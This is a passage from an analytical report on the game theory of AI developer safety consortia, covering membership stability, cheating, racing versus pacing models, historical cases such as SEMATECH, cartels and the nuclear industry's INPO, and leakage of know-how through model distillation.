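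Members could pay a reluctant outsider to join. In the safety example with a leakage rate of 0.8, a fifth firm would lose 0.8 by joining a group of four, while the four members would gain 4.5 each. A payment of 1 would persuade it. But each original member could then earn 13.3 by leaving, compared with 12.5 minus its share of the payment if it stayed. To stop all five from wanting to leave, the group would need 66.5 in total, but it has only 62.5. Side payments among identical firms can't fill this gap because they only redistribute the total. They can work if the original four have bound themselves to stay, which requires an enforceable contract.

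The 1998 version of the Yi and Shin model supports government subsidies for consortia that do basic research with high spillovers, because the subsidies would encourage more firms to join. Hauenschild and Sander (2008), in *Spillovers, Stable R&D Cooperations, and Social Welfare*, also see room for government action, since the group that is best for society is rarely stable. They warn, though, that stable sizes vary greatly with the spillovers, the form of cooperation and the test of stability, so a government without the necessary information could do harm. This warning applies strongly to AI, where a regulator would need to know whether members are excluding firms or firms are refusing to join before it could choose the right remedy.

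### Benefits for members only

A group can also offer something that outsiders don't get. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995, 1997), whose proposal Heumesser discusses, suggested linking an environmental treaty, which benefits everyone, to an agreement on research or trade cooperation that benefits only its members. A country could not sign one without the other.

Let v be the value of such a reward to each member in the safety example. The condition for staying becomes

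k²/2 + v ≥ σ(k − 1)² + 1/2.

At a leakage rate of 0.8, a reward of 0.8 is enough to keep a group of five together, but a group of ten needs a reward of 15.3. Each of those ten firms already earns 50 from the safety effort, so the reward would have to add almost a third to that. If all know-how leaked, the group of ten would need a reward of 31.5.

Heumesser notes that access to a shared market, one such reward, loses value as more countries receive it, because they compete there. The first members may then deny later ones the reward or refuse to admit them at all. A safety seal that large customers require might keep its value better, since a firm would lose most by being the only one without it. Shared know-how works as a reward only while it stays inside the group.

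Firms could also promise to stay out of one another's markets. When firms choose both their research partners and whether to make such promises, research alliances may be stable only if the promises exist. An unusually long-lasting research alliance could therefore suggest that its members have divided up the market, which antitrust law generally forbids. Customers lose from the reduced competition, but they can still be better off than with no cooperation at all, because joint research lowers costs.

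### Whether to withhold safety benefits

Members can't withhold every benefit of safety work from outsiders. Outside firms also gain when members prevent a disaster that would have turned the public against all AI companies, and they can pick up impatient customers when members delay a model. Members have more control over specific know-how, such as a filter, a set of tests or an early warning about an attack, so a group that wants to lower σ would have to start with that know-how.

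Withholding know-how could make even the excluded firms safer if it brought enough others into the group. In the ten-firm example, each outsider gets a benefit of 12.8 from the effort of four members when the leakage rate is 0.8. If members withhold enough to lower the rate to 0.5, a group of any size is stable. If two firms still refuse to join on any terms, each now gets 32 from the other eight, because there are twice as many members and each does twice as much.

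If nobody new joins, however, the four members have only reduced each outsider's benefit from 12.8 to 8, leaving outsiders' models more dangerous than they had to be. Members may also suffer from accidents that harm the whole industry, a loss the example doesn't count. The example also treats all safety know-how as interchangeable, but a missing fix for a weapons-related jailbreak could matter far more than a missing tool for routine testing.

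The case for withholding is therefore weakest for fixes that prevent serious harm. Members should generally give these to any developer that will install them, even though that makes membership less attractive. They could still reserve benefits whose absence would cost an outsider money without reducing safety, such as a recognised seal or staff time for testing one another's models. Capability know-how would be a stronger attraction, but it would help members build more powerful models sooner and give them the same reason to turn competitors away as in the research ventures.

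## Cheating by members and the choice between racing and pacing

The membership test assumes that members keep their promises. But a firm can stay in the consortium, benefit from its partners' restraint and quietly break the rules. If no court enforces the agreement, the main deterrent is the loss of future cooperation.

### When keeping a promise pays

Let C now stand for a member's profit per period when everyone keeps the agreement, D for its profit in a period when it alone cheats, and N for its profit under open rivalry, when nobody holds back. D is the largest of the three and N the smallest. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. Suppose each member follows a grim trigger strategy, which means it cooperates until somebody cheats and never cooperates again after that.

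A firm that keeps the agreement earns C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With D = 16, C = 10 and N = 6, cheating raises a member's payoff by 6 once and lowers it by 4 in every later period, so cooperation holds only if δ is at least 0.6. If outsiders take 2 from each member whenever the members hold back, C falls to 8 while D and N stay the same. The gain from cheating then rises to 8, the loss in each later period falls to 2, and the threshold for δ rises to 0.8.

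A period in this calculation is the time a cheater has before the others respond, so δ depends on how quickly they notice as well as on interest rates. If a firm values a dollar of profit next year at 80 cents today, δ is 0.8 when its partners need one year to notice cheating and 0.64 when they need two. The agreement would survive a two-year delay if there were no outsiders, but with outsiders it barely survives a delay of one year.

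Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, argues that a small number of AI companies implies a high δ, because future deals within a small group are nearly certain. That seems right only if the companies expect to keep competing. If a developer expects that whichever company first reaches some capability will win the market permanently, it has little future cooperation to lose.

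### How spillovers affect the temptation

Most economic work on joint research covers the partners' profits when they keep their agreement. Kesteloot and Veugelers (1995), in *Stable R&D Cooperation with Spillovers*, studied the incentive to cheat in a repeated game. In their model, large involuntary spillovers raise both the profit from cooperation and the gain from cheating. Cooperation may therefore be easier to sustain where spillovers are low, as in applied research, at least when the firms make competing products.

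The two-firm model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin can illustrate this. The table uses the same numbers as before and adds the case where one firm departs from the joint research plan for one period while its partner sticks to it.

| Spillover rate (β) | Profit under rivalry (N) | Profit from cooperating (C) | Profit from cheating (D) | Lowest δ that sustains the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15.41 | 15.53 | 15.65 | 0.50 |
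| 0.8 | 16.16 | 17.36 | 18.65 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 16.33 | 20.00 | 24.50 | 0.55 |

When everything leaks, the plan requires 4 units of research from each firm, but a cheater does only 1.75 and uses its partner's results. The threshold rises only a little, though, and it also rises when β falls below one half, reaching 0.55 when nothing leaks. At low spillovers the plan requires less research than each firm wants to do, so a cheater does more. The advantage Kesteloot and Veugelers describe for low spillovers therefore depends on the details of the model.

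They also found that deliberate sharing raises the profit from cooperation and reduces the temptation to cheat. One likely reason is that firms can stop sharing with a cheater but can't stop a leak. Suppose only 20% of results leak on their own and the partners share the rest. Cooperating still earns 20 and cheating 24.50, but the sharing ends with the agreement, and profits then fall to 12.31. This lowers the minimum δ that sustains the plan from 0.55 to 0.37.

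This assumes the cheater still shares whatever it discovers. If it could secretly keep its own results while receiving all of its partner's, cheating would earn 34.03 and the threshold would rise to 0.65. Partners can limit this risk by exchanging results in small batches, so that neither has ever received much more than it has given.

### When cheating is hard to see

In practice, members may not know whether anyone has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), the classic treatment of this problem, studies a price cartel with uncertain demand. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that somebody has secretly sold more than agreed, or that demand was weak. In the model, firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below, they compete openly for several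 periods and then return to cooperation. These price wars break out even though nobody has cheated, because if the firms excused every low price as bad luck, cheating would go unpunished.

The repeated-game condition can include such errors. Let f be the probability of a false alarm in a period when everyone cooperates, and h the probability of an alarm when one firm cheats. If an alarm ends cooperation for good, the condition becomes

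δ ≥ (D − C) / [(1 − f)(D − C) + (h − f)(C − N)].

With f = 0.1 and h = 0.6, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.6 to 0.81. With outsiders taking 2 from each member, it rises from 0.8 to 0.98. With shorter price wars, false alarms would do less harm, but cheating would also be deterred less.

*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports laboratory tests of this theory and a related one, in which monitoring helped participants to collude but information about demand did not. Their behaviour looked more like permanent price wars than the temporary ones in Green and Porter's model. If companies behave the same way, one false alarm could do lasting damage to an agreement.

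Research effort is usually harder to observe than prices. Cabral (2000) analysed firms that cannot see how much effort their partners put into research. In some cases, these firms do best by charging less than the monopoly price at first, even though they could sustain that price, because this gives them the right incentive to invest.

Leaks of know-how make monitoring even harder. A competitor that releases a surprisingly strong model may have broken a promise to slow down, had a good idea of its own, or learned a method from someone else. If this confusion raises the probability of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.3 while h stays at 0.6, no value of δ is high enough to sustain the agreement in the example without outsiders.

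### A model of racing and pacing

A firm that breaks a pacing agreement may also raise the risk of a disaster that would hurt the firm itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build a two-firm model around this shared danger. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress.

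The state of the game consists of the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm, and z is the frontier's distance above the threshold.

As long as the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, the hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster threatens to occur, is

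λ₀ + φ(z).

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in risk when the frontier passes the threshold, and φ(z) is additional risk that rises or stays the same as the distance increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because models already above the threshold stay risky until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

e^(uA₁ − wA₂),

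where A₁ and A₂ are the two capabilities. The letters u and w replace the paper's own symbols, since β already means the spillover rate. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate u, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at the rate w. Because u is larger than w, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, so firms slow down only to avoid a disaster.

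Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader chooses its best response, which may be to race for a while and then pause until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold and move at speed g if they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause, but if they are so far above it that they would lose too much by waiting, they race.

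### Whether firms would rather pace or race

The comparison is simplest if the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Suppose that both firms start on the threshold and discount future profits at the rate r. If both pace, their profits grow at g(u − w) and they face no risk, so for each dollar of current annual profit a firm is worth

1 / (r − g(u − w)).

If both race, profits grow at the full rate u − w, but the hazard counts against them like extra discounting. A firm is then worth

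1 / (r + λ − (u − w)).

Pacing is at least as good if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(u − w).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5) and racing makes profits grow at 0.2 a year, the threshold hazard is 0.1 a year. With λ = 0.12 and r = 0.25, pacing is worth 6.67 years of current profit and racing is worth 5.88.

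### When racing or pacing is an equilibrium

Both firms may prefer pacing and still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore ask which patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour. In their main result, each firm's speed depends only on the current state and not on who did what earlier.

The result uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it. The example in the table keeps g = 0.5 and sets u = 0.3 and w = 0.1, so profits still grow at 0.2 when both race.

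| Effective hazard | In the example, per year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(u − w) | Below 0.10 | Yes | No lasting joint pacing from the threshold |
| From (1 − g)(u − w) to (1 − g)u | 0.10 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)u | Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of payoffs. A firm that races from the threshold sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same risk whether or not its rival slows down, and it earns more profit if the rival does. Racing therefore gives it at least the payoff from joint racing. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from joint pacing, no firm will stick to pacing.

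Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A leader that slows down can do well if its rival catches up and then paces too. If the rival will race forever, the leader gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. In one of the paper's examples, slowing down against such a rival is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader prefers to race.

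Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. It gives up growth of (1 − g)u but avoids a larger hazard. With a constant hazard, faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the upper from 0.15 to 0.06. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even as g approaches 1.

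Firms can also react to past behaviour, as in the repeated game. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)u, a grim trigger can sustain permanent joint pacing from the threshold exactly when both firms always value it at least as highly as joint racing. The result needs no separate condition on the gain from cheating, because firms see each other's progress immediately and a cheater has no time to profit before its rival responds.

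So firms are least likely to pace when they think the danger is small. The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. Real developers may disagree about it, and a developer that estimates it to be below the lower cutoff would refuse to pace. But the model may be too pessimistic in assuming that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to society.

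### Hidden internal models

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L, during which a new model stays hidden and does not yet affect profits or risk. A firm can therefore race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices.

Joint racing is now an equilibrium at any level of risk. Whether joint pacing is also an equilibrium depends on the hazard. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at every lag. If it is between the cutoffs and the hazard itself always stays below the upper one, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. The table applies the paper's formula to the example with r = 0.25.

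| Constant hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 8 months |
| 0.11 | 17 months |
| 0.12 | 39 months |

Secrecy is most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Stronger rivalry also shortens the permissible lag. If u is 0.5 and w is 0.3, profits still grow at 0.2 when both firms race, but the longest permissible lag at a hazard of 0.11 falls from 17 months to 5. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could reduce the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research.

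Know-how doesn't leak in this model. If it leaked between the two firms, each would gain less from racing secretly, just as copying reduces the gain from rushing in the prisoner's dilemma. In the research agreement with high spillovers, leaks made cheating more attractive, because the cheater did too little research and used its partner's. Spillovers between members may therefore help them keep a promise to slow down, even though they make a promise to invest harder to keep.

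The model also has no outsider, and adding one could change its main result. At g = 0.5, an outsider that is one year of full-speed development behind two pacing firms would catch up with them after two years. If it kept racing, the two firms could no longer hold the frontier at the safety threshold by pacing.

### When stopping is permanent

In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In this earlier model, two firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. The danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

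If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they don't race forever, provided that the risk of going further eventually outweighs the profit. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too. They still push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would, and they can push it further.

When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection rules these out but creates another problem, because each firm would like to stop second and so keeps developing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. The extra progress this causes shrinks as detection gets faster.

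Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, in a case where both firms would already prefer to stop if the other did. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because waiting for the rival to stop becomes more attractive than stopping first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

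An outsider close to the frontier that openly refuses to stop would resemble the type that never stops, except that the members would know for certain that it won't stop. More trust between the members wouldn't solve that problem.

### Other models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) presents an earlier and simpler model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer safety precautions. In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, which also rises when teams know more about one another.

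This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. The findings differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what the others do. A team can use information to work out how much safety it must sacrifice to win, but not to punish a cheater. Knowing a competitor's capabilities is therefore more useful to members of an AI consortium if they can change course in response.

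Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy those who earn more. Teams that skip safety precautions work s times as fast as careful ones, but they lose everything with probability p. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the profits along the way. Two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams also share it, but they reach it s times as fast if they avoid a setback. Both are therefore better off being careful if 1 > s(1 − p), or

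p > 1 − 1/s.

But a careless team always beats a careful one to the prize. For careful behaviour to spread by imitation, the risk must be higher:

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, all teams would do better by being careful, yet the population drifts towards carelessness. Below 0.33, teams do better by being careless, so Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could reduce welfare. In the basic model, however, setbacks hurt only the team that causes them, and welfare excludes people outside the race.

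The follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, finds that starting carefully and then copying the other team's last move does not make short races safer. This fits the repeated-game condition, since a threat to retaliate does little to deter cheating when one large prize will soon settle the race. Sanctions that slow careless teams down can help, but they can also hold back useful innovation. Careful teams can also reward one another, for instance by exchanging knowledge or staff.

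*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines two rival states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each decides whether to deploy it now or wait until it understands the risks better. Safety improvements can backfire, because a state may respond by deploying a more powerful version. In one example, both states always deploy the strongest version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys it. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

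Leaks of safety know-how can do harm, because a partial fix that reaches a competitor may lead it to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The danger is smaller when rivals are so hostile that they would deploy anyway, since the fix then simply makes deployment safer.

*The IAEA Solution*, a related draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a deal in which a leader gives a laggard some of its older discoveries, and in return the laggard stops doing its own research. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

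When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both accept it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share know-how. Offering cash can work less well than sharing know-how. If the leader only pays the laggard to stay out, the lead keeps growing until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal.

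None of these models includes an outsider.

| Model | Does know-how leak? | Who takes part? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, both papers | No | Two firms |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, each team's capability is fixed | Any number of teams, all racing |
| Han and colleagues, both papers | No, although careful teams can share it as a reward | Two or more teams, all racing |
| Stafford and colleagues | No, each side learns on its own | Two rival states, or more in an extension |
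| Stafford and Trager | No, the leader decides what to share | Two states |

Leaks would weaken the bargain in the last model. The laggard would get part of the leader's know-how without giving up its own research, so the leader would have less to offer. An outsider that learned from either of them could also become a serious competitor, and the leader would then need a second bargain with it. Stafford and colleagues think that if secrets were impossible to keep, two hostile rivals at the same level might take fewer risks than a leader and a desperate laggard. But openness could also turn weak competitors into capable ones, and they suspect that each additional competitor would make waiting for a safer version less attractive.

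## What earlier research consortia and cartels show

Older industries offer some evidence on whether the models' predictions hold. Economists have measured what research consortia in the United States and Japan achieved and how long price cartels lasted. American nuclear utilities have run a safety consortium since 1979.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese competitors had taken much of their market. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that the Department of Defense paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers, who made up more than half of the 400 technical staff and stayed for 6 to 30 months.

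SEMATECH tested manufacturing equipment and taught members how to evaluate machines, lay out factories and reduce defects. It did not design or sell chips. Members kept their product designs to themselves and could do as much of their own research as they liked.

At first, SEMATECH tried to keep the benefits for its members. Equipment makers that developed a machine with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's know-how for the first two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected, and SEMATECH suspended the sales ban in late 1991. It also gave up the exclusive licences. Members kept only an option to get new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

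SEMATECH spent about $130 million on equipment makers' projects in 1991, up from under $30 million in 1989. Any chipmaker, member or not, could eventually buy the better machines. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their departure in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. The timing fits the prediction that firms leave when membership brings fewer exclusive benefits. But the three firms complained that SEMATECH was handing out grants instead of developing manufacturing processes, and eleven members stayed. The fees also favoured large firms. A company with chip sales of $50 million would have paid 2% of them, and one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5%.

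Irwin and Klenow asked whether membership in the Sematech consortium made firms spend more on research that also helps others, or less because they no longer duplicated one another's work. They compared 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each firm's age, past spending and lasting differences between firms. Membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, or about $300 million a year across all members in the sample. This supports the prediction that firms which pool results can spend less without slowing their progress, but the estimates of members' productivity were too imprecise to show whether progress held up.

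In their model, if all members were alike, a fall of 1.4 points would mean that each dollar SEMATECH spent saved each member about 9 cents of its own research spending, or $1.20 across all fourteen. On this rough estimate, the consortium was only slightly more efficient than separate research. Each member still saved more than it paid, 2.4% of its sales against 1%, because the government and the other thirteen firms paid the rest.

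The sample included only six of the fourteen members because it was limited to firms whose main business was chips. Members' research spending rose after 1988, from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales, but non-members' spending rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. If SEMATECH caused some of the non-members' increase, the estimate exaggerates its effect on members. *SEMATECH Revisited*, which the National Research Council published in 2003, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. But seven of the eight published estimates are more than twice their standard errors, so the small number of members in the sample is the greater concern.

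### Japanese research consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) examines about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. It compares members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project with those of similar firms that did not take part. In the comparison that best accounted for differences between firms, membership raised a firm's American patents in the field by about 5%. American patents are a better measure of quality than Japanese ones because Japanese companies usually sought them only for their most promising ideas.

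Patent growth was higher in consortia with more potential for spillovers, which Branstetter and Sakakibara measured by how similar the members' patent portfolios were, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same mix of technologies. In one estimate, 0.1 more overlap went with about 7% more growth in patents. When members competed with one another in an additional 10% of their product markets, patent growth was about 5% lower. The result for spillovers held in a stricter test that allowed for unmeasured differences between consortia, but the result for rivalry was no longer statistically significant. Consortia also did better when they worked on basic research, while the size of their budgets mattered little.

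Non-members also patented more in the targeted fields. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that know-how may have leaked to non-members, but the government may also have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway.

Members seem to have held back results. The consortium, not the firm, often owned any patents from the joint work. Members' advantage over non-members shrank around the time most projects were ending and then grew again, as if firms had waited until they could patent discoveries in their own names. Companies also ran private research alongside the joint project when they saw commercial potential in it. In the repeated-game example, a partner that secretly kept its own results made cooperation harder to sustain. These consortia continued anyway, perhaps because the government paid part of the cost.

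*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that firms that often joined consortia spent more on research. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, spent less. The theory allows for both outcomes. The Japanese government tried to bring together firms with complementary skills, and such firms had less work to duplicate than SEMATECH's chipmakers, which were testing the same machines.

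### How long cartels last and what ends them

Price cartels are better evidence of how long cooperation can last, because most had no government holding them together and outsiders profited from the members' restraint. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews statistical studies of cartels and case studies of 19 industries. Average duration in the statistical studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The 50 cartels in the case studies lasted 14 years on average, but the median was six. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

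The next table shows how often cheating and entry contributed to a cartel's breakdown. Some cartels broke down for several reasons, and others ended because of war or prosecution.

| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | New competitors or substitute products |
|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 44% | 26% |
| 29 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 59% | 41% |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% |
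| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% |

These figures combine cheating with open disputes, for instance over market shares, which may be why cheating appears at least as dangerous as entry. In the case studies, which separate the two, entry ended just over a third of the 50 cartels, failed bargaining about a quarter, and cheating only three. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that entry and bargaining problems are the most frequent causes of failure. The exact proportions are uncertain because researchers can only study cartels that left records or got caught.

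Cartel members can find bargaining easier as they gain experience, but entry also becomes more likely over time because outsiders have longer to respond to high prices. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, and each attempt collapsed within a year or two because newcomers could easily enter the market. Cartel members may also be slow to adopt new technology, which gives newcomers another opportunity to enter. AI developers that slowed down together would face a similar danger from newcomers.

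Lasting cartels seldom relied on the threat of a price war. Citric acid producers in the 1990s exchanged monthly sales figures, and any company that had exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. About a third had such compensation schemes, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though retaliation may have been a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. Members close to bankruptcy also made cartels less stable, as the repeated-game model predicts for firms that care little about future profits.

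These findings suggest that an agreement to pace AI development should include a way to correct small violations. For example, a developer that released a model too early might have to wait longer before releasing the next one.

### The nuclear industry's safety consortium

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and shares lessons among them.

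The accident threatened every operator because the country had other ways to make electricity and could have closed all its nuclear plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote one utility's chief executive: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." They argue that banks had less reason to police one another before the 2008 financial crisis because people consider the financial sector essential. The nuclear plants' owners also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, in effect makes them insure one another.

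INPO has no legal authority over the utilities and works through peer pressure, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. At the time of the report, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months. Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities. Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives every company's grade, from one (best) to five (worst), a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment".

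The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but it softened its criticism because chief executives worried about the consequences. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and its then head, James Ellis, said discussions became more candid. AI developers might likewise report problems more openly to a small group of inspectors than to all their competitors.

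INPO's influence became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers failed to fix problems after repeated inspections. An industry panel harshly criticised the company's leadership, and the company's board then pushed the top managers into early retirement. A plant's rating also affects its insurance premiums, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A members-only benefit like this can keep a group together. Even so, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

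In the 1980s, a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, output had reached 91% and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, according to testimony by Ellis in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the industry also consolidated, regulators rewarded reliable plants and the government kept up its own inspections. Greenpeace criticises INPO for its secrecy and for failing to prevent a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002.

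Leaks to outsiders mattered little because every utility that ran a nuclear plant belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Regulators set the prices utilities could charge, so a utility lost little when another copied its safety methods. Better safety also recovered part of its cost by preventing shutdowns, during which a plant earns nothing.

Both conditions have weakened. Many plants now sell power in wholesale markets, where prices have reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour while a nuclear plant's running costs are about $15. Taylor and Wolak warn that such prices could tempt an owner to keep an unsafe reactor running. Outsiders are also appearing. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. At least one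 more hoped to join, but another thought it too early to commit. An accident at one of these companies could still hurt every member.

### How AI development compares

| Case | Similarities with AI development | Differences in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Firms can save money by sharing test methods | A consortium could not protect its know-how by holding back machines |
| Japanese consortia | Members with similar technology can learn a lot from one another | Leading developers compete directly, while many of the Japanese members did not |
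| Price cartels | Outsiders gain when members hold back | Outsiders can also copy what members know |
| INPO | One company's accident could harm the whole industry | Developers compete for customers, and some will probably stay outside |

AI also changes much faster than these industries did. SEMATECH's two-year licences would outlast the lead that Amodei thinks American developers usually have over Chinese models. If inspectors came every 17 months, as INPO's once did, a model could be obsolete before they returned. But an agreement to slow down might need to last only a year or two, and many price cartels survived longer than that.

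Foreign competitors pose a problem that INPO never had, since American utilities didn't compete with Chinese utilities for customers. SEMATECH excluded foreign-owned firms, and in 1988 it turned down an American subsidiary of Hitachi. That made sense for a group trying to catch up with Japan, but without Chinese developers, a pacing agreement would leave out some of the outsiders that matter most. In the international cartels, companies from different countries cooperated for years without a court to enforce their agreements. But those companies all wanted higher prices, and Chinese developers may not want a slower pace.

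It's also unclear whether an AI accident would threaten every developer. If people could easily do without AI, developers would have the same reason to police one another as nuclear utilities had. As businesses and governments come to depend on it, AI may become more like finance, where a disaster at one firm is less likely to close the others. Developers could then put less pressure on one another even as the potential damage from an accident grows.

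The older industries could also sell their products without giving away much know-how. Customers can't learn how to run a reactor safely from the electricity they buy, or how to run a chip factory from the chips they use. An AI consortium could keep its research secret and still leak know-how through its members' ordinary sales, because customers can use distillation to train their own models on the outputs they buy.

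## Leakage through model distillation

Because of distillation, a safety consortium's leakage rate depends partly on what its members sell and how much of a model's reasoning they show customers.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on answers produced by another, the teacher. The student's developer writes many prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. The developer saves the answers and, where possible, the teacher's written reasoning. It then removes duplicates and mistakes, such as code that fails its tests, and trains the student to produce the remaining text in response to the same prompts.

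*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) dates distillation to 2015, when Google researchers developed it for image and speech recognition. In that version, the student model learned to match the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to language models don't normally reveal these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore argues in his newsletter Interconnects that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data (text written by a model).

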